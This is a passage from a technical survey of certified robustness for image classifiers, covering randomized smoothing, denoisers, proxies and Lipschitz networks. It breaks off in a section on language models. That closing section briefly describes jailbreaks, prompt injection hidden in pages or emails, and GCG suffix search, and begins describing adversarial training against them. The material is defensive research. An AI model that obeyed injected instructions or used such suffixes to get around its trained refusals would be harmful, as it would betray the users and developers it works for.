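The proof for two classes looks for the worst case. Adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All that anyone knows about f is that it labels a share p of the original cloud correctly, so its errors could lie anywhere in the rest. Moving the cloud multiplies the density of copies by the largest factor at the points furthest along δ. The errors therefore do most harm if they fill the region beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions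 apart.) In that worst case, the share of correct votes after the change is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. A change of length 0.5 would leave at least 91% of the votes correct. A change of length 1 can move one colour value across its whole range, or 100 values by about 25/255 each.

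Cohen and colleagues also proved that this is the largest radius the vote shares alone can guarantee. For any longer change, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x, but its smoothed version g gives a different answer after the change. The formula gives the exact distance to the boundary for a two-class linear classifier, but it can greatly underestimate the distance for other classifiers. They constructed an example in which g gives the same answer everywhere, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

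### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and pick the most common class.
2. Classify a large fresh batch, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p. The bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

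The second batch has to be fresh because the class that won the first batch may have won partly by luck.

If all n copies in the large batch agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n). This caps the radius, even for an image on which the network never makes a mistake. With α = 0.001 the caps are:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
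| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ |

At σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, no image can have a certified radius above 1.9. Ten times as much computation would raise this limit only to about 2.2.

A developer who tries to improve the vote by discarding noisy copies on which the network is unsure can break the guarantee. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a filter that discards nine copies in ten. If 90% of the surviving copies vote for one class, putting 0.9 into the formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But the theorem applies to the probability that a copy survives and votes for the class, which is 0.09. If a single runner-up has the other 0.01, the correct radius is 0.49σ. Using 0.9 is wrong because the share of copies that survive can change as the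 attacker alters the image.

Khilji and colleagues found images on which AuditVotes, a published filter, changed its answer within the radius calculated from the surviving votes alone. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this without extra passes through the network.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to g, but users only approximate g by taking a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the image. The vote can differ from g's answer, so the program abstains when the vote is close, which keeps such errors rare. When Cohen and colleagues increased the number of copies per image from 100 to 10,000 on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the share of images their classifier got right rose from 65% to 69%, and the share on which it abstained fell from 12% to 1%.

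An attacker can exploit the abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. The change cannot alter g's answer, but it can bring the winning class's share of the vote so close to half that the program keeps abstaining. Developers can guard against this by certifying a smaller radius, within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

Each certificate is also false with probability up to α. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a certified classifier that doesn't use random sampling, argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates rules smoothing out for security-critical uses. Its claim that lowering the rate takes far more copies is overstated, because the number needed for a given cap grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles that number. With 100,000 copies, the same change lowers the cap from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.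 Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy hardly depended on α.

The first point is harder to answer, because α is always above zero. If a user requests a certificate for the same unsafe image 1,000 times at α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%.

### How noise lowers accuracy

More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet for each of three noise levels. The table gives the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier and its certified accuracy at different ℓ2 radii.

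| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the cap, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A developer has to choose σ in advance and use the same value for every input. If σ varied with the image, an attacker who altered the image could also change the noise level, and the simple proof would no longer hold.

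These networks were given noisy images throughout training, which matters because almost no noisy image resembles anything in an ordinary training set. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared networks trained with and without noise, at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified the correct class for 63.4% of images when the network had trained on noise and for 8.4% when it had not. On ImageNet, the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it provides almost no useful guarantees for one trained without noise.

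Training on noise adds very little computation because the program only adds random numbers to each image before the usual update. The noise level should match the one used for certification. Cohen and colleagues found that when the two levels differ, too much training noise does less harm than too little.

SmoothAdv, a 2019 method from Salman and others, adds adversarial training to randomised smoothing. An attack that fools the base classifier f on one noisy copy of an image may not change the vote, so SmoothAdv searches for a change that lowers the correct class's average probability over several noisy copies, and trains on noisy versions of the altered image. Each attack step needs a pass through the network for every copy. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 43% to 57.6%. MACER, from 2020, trains the network directly for a larger certified radius,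 without running attacks, and reached 59%.

### Removing the noise first

Another option is to denoise each noisy copy and then give it to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier that the vote smooths, and the theorem applies to the pair as it would to any other function.

The first denoisers built for this purpose were not very good. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a diffusion model, which has already learned to remove Gaussian noise. They only had to match two conventions. A diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √a, plus noise with variance 1 − a, where a depends on how far the noising has gone. Smoothing adds noise to the image at full strength. Multiplying the noisy copy by √a makes the two agree if

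$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a}{a}$$

For example, if σ is 1 on the diffusion model's scale, then a = 0.5 and the program multiplies the noisy copy by about 0.71.

Diffusion models usually generate a picture in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used the model's estimate of the clean image after a single step, which is much faster and made the classifier more accurate. They argue that the first step already has all the information in the noisy copy, but later steps add fresh noise and can only lose some of that information, leaving the denoiser to fill in what the picture shows.

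The ImageNet result involved no new training. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet for the main methods up to 2022, using the best noise level for each radius. DRT trains several networks to vote together.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 56.0% | 37.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| DRT, 2021 | 46.8% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
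| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The gain at a radius of 0.5 is very large, and clean accuracy there is 82.8%. Part of the gain comes from stronger networks trained on more data, which the earlier methods did not use. In Carlini and colleagues' own comparison, DRT is slightly ahead at radii of 1.5 and 2.0, although they describe their diffusion method as the best up to a radius of 2. At 3.0, where the noise is heaviest, the diffusion method is ten points behind.

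On CIFAR-10, a version of randomised smoothing with some extra training reached 65.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 71.6% under PGD at almost the same radius. The networks differ, but the six-point gap is small given that the certified figure is proven, while a stronger attack could still lower the PGD figure.

Researchers still use this recipe. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which tries to avoid using one noise level for all inputs, builds on diffusion denoisers and calls the denoisers' results state of the art. The 2022 figures may be hard to reproduce, though. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) also put a diffusion model in front of a large transformer, with σ = 0.5, and report 59.4% accuracy at radius zero and 51.6% at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues' clean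 accuracy at that nominal noise level was 77.1%, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way, perhaps in how they scale the images or the noise.

### Why the guarantee is weak in ℓ∞

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each value by t produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 388t. A certified ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to 1/388, or 0.66/255, which is less than one colour step. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require a radius of about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, that radius would require a σ of at least 1.6, and the first table shows that clean accuracy is already down to 44% at σ = 1.

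No conversion can guarantee, from the vote shares alone, that the answer stays the same when colour values change by more than R/388, because Cohen and colleagues' second theorem applies to every change longer than R, including one that alters all colour values equally.

Higher resolution does not improve the ℓ∞ guarantee. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height allows twice as much noise and twice the ℓ2 radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But the larger image has four times as many colour values, so the ℓ2 length of a given ℓ∞ change also doubles. Blum and others raised the problem for smoothing more generally in *Random smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images* (2020).

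### What certification costs

Smoothing does most of its computation after training, for every image, whereas adversarial training takes a lot of computation during training but leaves the finished classifier as fast as any other. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. They tested only 500 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate from the ImageNet time that certifying all 50,000 would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

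The 1,500 hours are an extrapolation from Cohen and colleagues' 2019 timings. Graphics cards have become faster since then, but networks have also grown. Lin and colleagues report 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image for a vision transformer on data-centre graphics cards. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier processes 825 noisy copies per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. Lin and colleagues needed more than 11 minutes per CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a very small computer, even with a compact network.

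The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer noisy copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified a 50-layer ImageNet network with 2,000 copies per image, including those used to choose the class. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, its certified accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 46% for Cohen and colleagues with 100,000 copies. Using 2,000 copies lowers the maximum certifiable radius to about 2.7σ, but this only matters for larger radii. Much of the reported computation is therefore unnecessary for a developer who needs a small radius.

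A program can also stop early once the vote is clear. Lin and colleagues tested a 2024 method of this kind that took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5, with nearly identical certified accuracy. The saving is smaller when the starting budget is smaller. In Park and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, two adaptive methods still used about 5,900 and 7,300 of a possible 10,000 copies. Properly designed early stopping keeps the guarantee for each input, unlike the more ambitious proposals below.

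### Replacing the vote with a formula

Lin and colleagues' Laplace-Bridged Smoothing estimates the effect of noise without running the network on noisy copies of the image. It approximates the network with a linear function near the image, calculates how Gaussian noise would spread the class scores under that approximation, and converts the result into a probability distribution over classes. It then draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, which is much faster than running the network. Processing an ImageNet image takes 10.8 seconds.

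Lin and colleagues report that the method also needs no training on noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, they give certified accuracies of 85.4% at radius zero and 81.1% at radius 0.5 for a network trained without noise.

These figures should not count as certified accuracy, because smoothing's theorem applies to the network's real votes, not to an approximation of them. When Lin and colleagues sampled real votes from a network without noise training, only 8.4% of images had a provable majority for the correct class. The new method's confidence bound covers the error from drawing a limited number of samples from the approximate distribution, but not the error of the approximation itself. Lin and colleagues prove that the approximation error shrinks as the spread of the class scores goes to zero, but their bound has an unknown constant, and noise with σ = 0.5 is not small. Carlini and colleagues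 also note that ordinary networks often have almost no accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.5, which makes a certified 81.1% for such a network very hard to believe.

### Surrogates and proxies

RRISE trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from the clean image in a single pass. Park and colleagues first collect votes from 10,000 noisy copies of every training image, then train the surrogate to match the vote shares. Its predictions can be too high, so they compare them with real votes on a separate set of images and find a correction d that is large enough for most of them. The certified radius is

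$$\tilde R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q-d)$$

where q is the surrogate's predicted share for the winning class. If q is 0.90, d is 0.05 and σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.26.

On CIFAR-10, RRISE certified 70.3% of images correctly at radius zero, compared with 70.9% using real votes. The largest gap on any of four datasets was 0.84 percentage points. Collecting the votes takes a lot of compute, so RRISE uses less in total than full sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 images, and less than adaptive sampling only after about 200,000. The main results allow a failure probability of 25% for both methods, which is 250 times the usual level, and include no dataset larger than Tiny ImageNet.

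A more serious weakness is that the correction d is only valid for images drawn in the same way as the calibration images, which excludes images an attacker has already altered. The surrogate is an ordinary network without noise, so an attacker may be able to make it predict a large majority for the wrong class. A certificate calculated from real votes would still be valid at the altered image.

Zargarbashi and colleagues designed their method, ProxC, with altered images in mind. They keep a vote of 50 noisy copies to choose the class, but replace the certification step with a proxy, which approves an image if the network's confidence on one more noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run full certification on n calibration images, between 200 and 500 in their tests, and count the m images that the proxy would approve but full certification does not. They pick the lowest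 threshold for which

$$\frac{1+m}{n+1}\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here α is the error rate they will accept and r is the radius. The right-hand side is smaller than α because an attacker can raise the proxy's chance of approving an image, and the smoothing theorem limits by how much. With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. Meeting the 0.08% limit takes more than 1,200 calibration images even if m is zero. The table shows certified accuracy for a 50-layer ImageNet network.

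| Radius | Full sampling (2,000 passes) | ProxC (51 passes) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none |

This reduces the number of passes 39-fold, but is only worthwhile at small radii. A version that returns to full sampling whenever the proxy rejects an image approves about as many images as sampling alone, but at a radius of 0.14 it reduces the number of passes only 2.4-fold, to an average of 829.

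### A guarantee averaged over inputs

The two columns of the table also describe different kinds of guarantee. With ordinary smoothing, for every image x,

$$P_{\text{noise}}\big(\text{false certificate at }x\big)\le\alpha$$

The only thing left to chance is the noise. ProxC instead guarantees that

$$P_{\text{image, calibration set, noise}}\big(\text{false approval}\big)\le\alpha$$

for any attack within the radius, where a false approval means that the proxy approves an altered image although the attack has changed the answer. The first guarantee implies a bound on the average, but a bound on the average implies nothing about any particular image.

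Suppose 5% of the images a classifier receives show ambulances, every attack on an ambulance succeeds, and the proxy approves all of those attacks but no other successful ones. The average rate of false approvals is then 5%, so the guarantee with α = 0.05 holds even though the proxy is useless for ambulances. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed α for some classes and regions. It can also exceed α for a particular calibration set, because the guarantee averages over calibration sets too.

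The false-approval rate is also a share of all images, not just approved ones. At a radius of 0.14, ProxC approved 56% of images, so a 5% rate would mean about one approval in eleven was false. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a lower rate of 2.3% of images, or about one approval in 25.

Averaging matters most when attackers can choose the original image. ProxC assumes that original images come from the usual distribution and that the attacker only alters them. An attacker who can choose the original will pick one on which the proxy fails, and can reuse it. Ordinary smoothing has no such images, because the probability of a false certificate is at most α for every image. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using ProxC for tasks that tolerate a limited error rate, such as checking large datasets or deciding which inputs need full certification. RRISE's guarantee is also an average over inputs,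 so it can fail repeatedly on the same kind of image, even when the images are unaltered.

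## Networks with a bounded rate of change

Developers can build a network whose class scores cannot change faster than a known rate as the input changes. Certifying an image then takes one pass through the network, rather than the thousands that randomised smoothing needs. The certified radius follows from that rate and the difference between the two highest scores, with no sampling and no error probability. Such networks are harder to build than ordinary ones and, so far, less accurate.

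### From a gap between scores to a certified radius

Let F be the function that turns an image into a list of class scores. F is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

$$\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

for every image x and every change δ. The smallest L that works is F's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the scores can move as the image changes.

Suppose L is 1 and the top class A leads the runner-up B by a gap m. An attacker has to close that gap. If u is the change in the list of scores, the gap changes by u_A − u_B, and

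$$|u_A-u_B|\le\sqrt2\,\lVert u\rVert_2\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The first inequality is an equality when A falls and B rises by the same amount and no other score changes. The answer stays the same for every input change shorter than m/√2, or m/(√2L) for a general L.

For example, the smallest change in the scores that closes a gap of 0.2 lowers A by 0.1 and raises B by 0.1. That change has length √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.1414, so the change to the image must be at least that long. The usual test radius for these networks is 36/255, or about 0.1412, so a gap of 0.2 is just enough to rule out a successful attack within that radius.

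A wide gap is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 closed it. A network with a known L had a certified radius of 0.24. The tutorial also notes that a certificate proves only that the answer is stable, so a confidently wrong answer gets one too.

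### Why multiplying layer bounds is loose

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but the product of its layers' constants is an upper bound that is easy to compute. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. For a ReLU, it is 1.

The product is usually far too high because different layers stretch their inputs in different directions. Suppose one layer triples the first of two values and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 9. Ten such pairs give a bound of about 3.5 billion. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes a 110-layer linear network with a true constant of about 235 and a product bound of about 10¹⁰. With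 a score gap of 100, the true constant would certify a radius of 0.3, and the product bound a radius of 7 × 10⁻⁹.

An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, can rotate or reflect a vector but cannot change its length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound of 1 is exact.

Limiting each layer's largest singular value to 1 would also give a valid bound, but the layers could then shrink the differences that separate the classes. If ten layers each halve a difference, it shrinks by a factor of 1,024. ReLU causes a similar loss by replacing negative values with zero. Most of these networks therefore use MaxMin, which takes values in pairs and puts the larger one first. This only reorders the values, so the vector's length stays the same.

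### How to keep layers orthogonal

After an ordinary gradient step, an orthogonal weight matrix W is no longer quite orthogonal. The simplest remedy is to penalize the squared entries of WᵀW − I, but training rarely brings the penalty to exactly zero, so the bound of 1 on the layer's rate of change no longer strictly holds.

Other methods penalize an estimate of each layer's Lipschitz constant, then use those estimates to compute the certificate. Developers usually get the estimates from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix until the vector settles on the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the true value from below. If it is 5% too low in each of 12 layers, their product is 46% too low and the certified radius is almost twice what it should be. Brau and colleagues describe an attack on the published code of one such method.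 The code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of the images.

Other methods let gradient descent change a free matrix and calculate an orthogonal W from it. Two of them start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one with Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform is

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$$

and the matrix exponential is

$$W=I+A+\tfrac{1}{2}A^2+\tfrac{1}{6}A^3+\cdots$$

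Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a block reflector instead:

$$W=I-2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

V is an unconstrained matrix with fewer columns than rows. W reverses the part of the input that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves the input's length. The matrix to invert has only as many rows as V has columns, so it is smaller than the one in the Cayley transform. A single block reflector cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. For example, it is always symmetric, so it cannot represent a quarter turn, though two applied in sequence can.

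Convolutions need an extra step because making each small filter orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform splits the convolution into one matrix per frequency, and the program applies the Cayley or block-reflector formula to each matrix. Lai and colleagues tested different layers in the same overall network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 4 million synthetic images. The table gives the number of convolutional layers they used and the certified accuracy at 36/255.

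| Method | Main cost | Layers | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Penalty on estimated constants | Power iteration during training | 12 | 78.1% |
| Cayley transform | A full-size inverse for every frequency | 6 | 77.7% |
| Matrix exponential | Several convolutions per layer, even after training | 12 | 78.2% |
| Block reflector | A smaller inverse for every frequency | 12 | 78.3% |

The Cayley network had only six layers because more would not fit in memory. Accuracy differs by just 0.6 points, so the choice depends mostly on time and memory. In a lighter ten-layer network, exponential layers took about as long to train as block-reflector layers, but up to eight times as long to run afterwards. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) explain in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* that the exponential method uses the first 5 terms of its series in training and 12 in use, and each term needs another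 convolution. They found the exponential method about three times slower to train than ordinary convolution. Cayley layers took much longer to train, but a developer can store the finished matrices after training and avoid computing the inverses again.

Methods that approximate W can also break the guarantee without any visible sign. For example, a truncated exponential may stretch some inputs slightly. Lai and colleagues tested LOT, which finds W by repeated approximation. With standard random starting weights, its matrices were still not orthogonal after 50 rounds, five times the recommended number. The software library *Orthogonium* (2025) provides many of these layers for PyTorch.

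### Training for a wide gap

A network with a constant of 1 can still have tiny gaps between its scores. To widen them, developers usually subtract a fixed offset from the correct class's score before calculating the loss, so the correct class has to lead by more than the offset.

The network cannot have a wide gap on every image, because the rate at which its scores change is bounded. Lai and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability given to the correct class after the offset. This factor is 0.17 when p is 0.3 and 0.00001 when p is 0.9, so images that already have a wide gap have almost no influence on the weights. On ImageNet, the new loss gave the largest gain, raising certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. A change to the architecture added half a point, and the block reflectors that give the network, BRONet, its name added another half,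 bringing certified accuracy to 37.6%.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different patches of an image, has no finite Lipschitz constant. For each patch, it multiplies that patch's features by those of every patch to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the patches' features using those weights. A change to one patch therefore changes both the weights and the features being averaged, and its effect on the weights grows with the size of the other patches' features.

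Take three patches with a single feature each, equal to t, R and −R, and set all learned weights to 1. The output for the first patch is

$$\frac{t\,e^{t^2}+R\,e^{tR}-R\,e^{-tR}}{e^{t^2}+e^{tR}+e^{-tR}}$$

This is zero at t = 0, where it rises at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Capping the features would give a finite constant, but it would grow with the square of the cap.

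Researchers have replaced the product of features with a squared distance, which gives a finite constant. But according to Delattre and Cao, the bound still grows slightly faster than the number of patches, which makes it useless for long inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### How LipNeXt stays orthogonal

In *LipNeXt*, Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Matt Fredrikson drop both attention and convolution. They also stop calculating W from free parameters. The weight matrix X starts out orthogonal, and each update moves it to another orthogonal matrix:

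1. Calculate the usual gradient and remove the part that would take X away from the orthogonal matrices.
2. Use the Adam optimiser, a standard way of scaling gradient steps, to turn the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ.
3. Replace X with X exp(Δ).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is too. Computing the full exponential at every step would be slow, but the steps in a large network are very small. The program therefore approximates it by I + Δ + Δ²/2 when the size of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. It adds a third-order term for sizes up to 0.25 and a fourth-order term for sizes up to 1, and computes the full exponential only for larger sizes.

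Leaving out the later terms makes each update stretch X slightly. For a rotation by an angle θ in one plane, the shortest version stretches lengths by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4). At the limit of 0.05, θ is about 0.035 and the stretch is two parts in ten million. If 100,000 such steps all stretched the same direction, the total stretch would be 2%. Across 32 layers, this could compound to a factor of about 1.9, making the certified radii almost twice what they should be.

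Hu and colleagues limit this drift by using a singular value decomposition to reset every singular value of X to 1 after each pass through the data. The decomposition is slow, but practical to run once per pass. They also steady the training with Lookahead, which regularly moves the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal (for example, the average of a quarter turn left and a quarter turn right is zero), so instead of averaging the matrices directly, they add up the Δs since the earlier point, halve the sum, and apply it from there.

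On CIFAR-10, removing the resets lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%, and removing Lookahead instead lowered it to 72.4%. The 72.3% figure may be too high, because the certificate assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 and nothing was correcting the drift.

Each block of the network shifts some channels by one pixel to combine neighbouring parts of an image. Hu and colleagues proved that if a single-channel filter wraps around at the image's edges and preserves all lengths, it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly change its sign. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them in each of four directions, and rotates them back. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy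 on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%.

### How much scale helps

This design made it possible to train much larger certified networks. The table compares their results on ImageNet with those of BRONet and of LiResNet, an earlier network that uses penalties on estimated constants. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Network | Weights | Synthetic images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
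|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LiResNet | 51 million | none | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | none | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | none | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | none | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | none | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
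| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt has 23 times as many weights as BRONet trained with synthetic images, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 is only half a point higher. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. Synthetic images added 3.1 points to BRONet's certified accuracy, so they might improve LipNeXt on ImageNet too.

Hu and colleagues also varied width and depth separately, on 400 of the ImageNet classes. The network in each row below has twice as many weights as the one in the row above, and the accuracies are certified at radius 1.

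| Width (32 layers) | Certified accuracy | Depth (width 2,048) | Certified accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

Adding layers stops helping at about 64, but widening the network adds 1.6 to 2.0 points each time the number of weights doubles, with no sign of the gain shrinking. On the full ImageNet, going from 1 to 2 billion weights added 1.3 points at radius 1.

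Larger networks are therefore closing the gap with randomised smoothing, but slowly. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1 in 2019, 14.6 points above the largest LipNeXt. At 1.3 to 2.0 points per doubling in size, catching up would take 7 to 11 more doublings, or hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. A better training method or more data seems more likely to close the gap.

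Larger networks also need enough data and training time to be useful. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, a LipNeXt four times larger gained 2.0 points at 36/255 but lost 2.6 at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Smaller networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising to new data, according to *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023). When Prach and colleagues gave every network 24 hours on one GPU, medium-sized networks usually beat the largest ones, which made fewer passes through the data.

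Smoothing also satisfies a Lipschitz condition, so the condition itself does not explain the gap. Brau and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, where σ is the noise level, and that Cohen and colleagues' radius follows from this. So functions with a bounded rate of change can certify far more ImageNet images at radius 1 than LipNeXt does. Researchers have not yet found a network that computes such a function in one pass.

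### Fast certificates for small changes

Certification takes only one pass, so a classifier can certify every input as it arrives. An image also gets the same result every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help an attacker, although it might with smoothing.

Rounding errors are still a risk. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a compact number format in which the next value above 1 is 1.0078. Brau and colleagues warn that the constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. A careful developer would recompute the singular values of the finished matrices in high precision and reduce the certified radius if any exceed 1.

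Training these networks takes a lot of compute. On one machine with eight H100 GPUs, a pass through ImageNet took 10.5 minutes for BRONet and the equivalent of 17.8 minutes for the largest LipNeXt. At that speed, BRONet's 400 passes would take about 70 hours.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger drawback for most users. The best clean accuracy in the ImageNet table is 57.0%, while Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier reached 82.8% with a certificate at a larger radius. Preparing LipNeXt for radius 1 lowered its clean accuracy to 41.0%.

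The certificates also cover only small changes. Delattre and Cao put the practical limit at a radius of about 0.5, compared with about 3 for smoothing. Some of the shortfall may arise because the certificates understate how much change the networks can withstand. On CIFAR-10, a medium-sized BRONet had a certified accuracy of 69.9% at a radius of 36/255 and an accuracy of 76.1% under AutoAttack. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, so the share of images that were neither certified nor successfully attacked grew from 6% to 22%.

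Spreading a change of ℓ2 length 36/255 equally over all the colour values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by less than two thirds of a step, where a step is 1/255. The certificate therefore does not guarantee robustness within the usual ℓ∞ budget of eight steps. Under AutoAttack at that budget, the larger BRONet was 21.0% accurate, compared with 73.71% for the best adversarially trained network.

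## Text classifiers and language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network can process. To build a spam filter from a language model, developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs classes. The resulting filter reads whole sentences, whereas early filters added up scores for single words, but attackers can still evade it.

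### Why text is hard to search

An image attack can change a colour value slightly, but a text attack has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient only roughly indicates which swaps will help. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one email has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token endings, which is too many to test. The usual attack in this research, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist swaps and then runs the model on each candidate.

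No norm measures how much an edit changes a text's meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, and a paraphrase can change every token while keeping the meaning. Researchers therefore count edits or let the attacker add a fixed number of tokens, but neither rule covers everything a spammer might write.

Language models that write answers face two further attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

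### Training on searched text or on continuous changes

R2D2, a 2024 method from Mazeika and others, trains on searched text. It looks for a suffix s that makes a harmful answer ŷ to the prompt x as likely as possible, and then minimises

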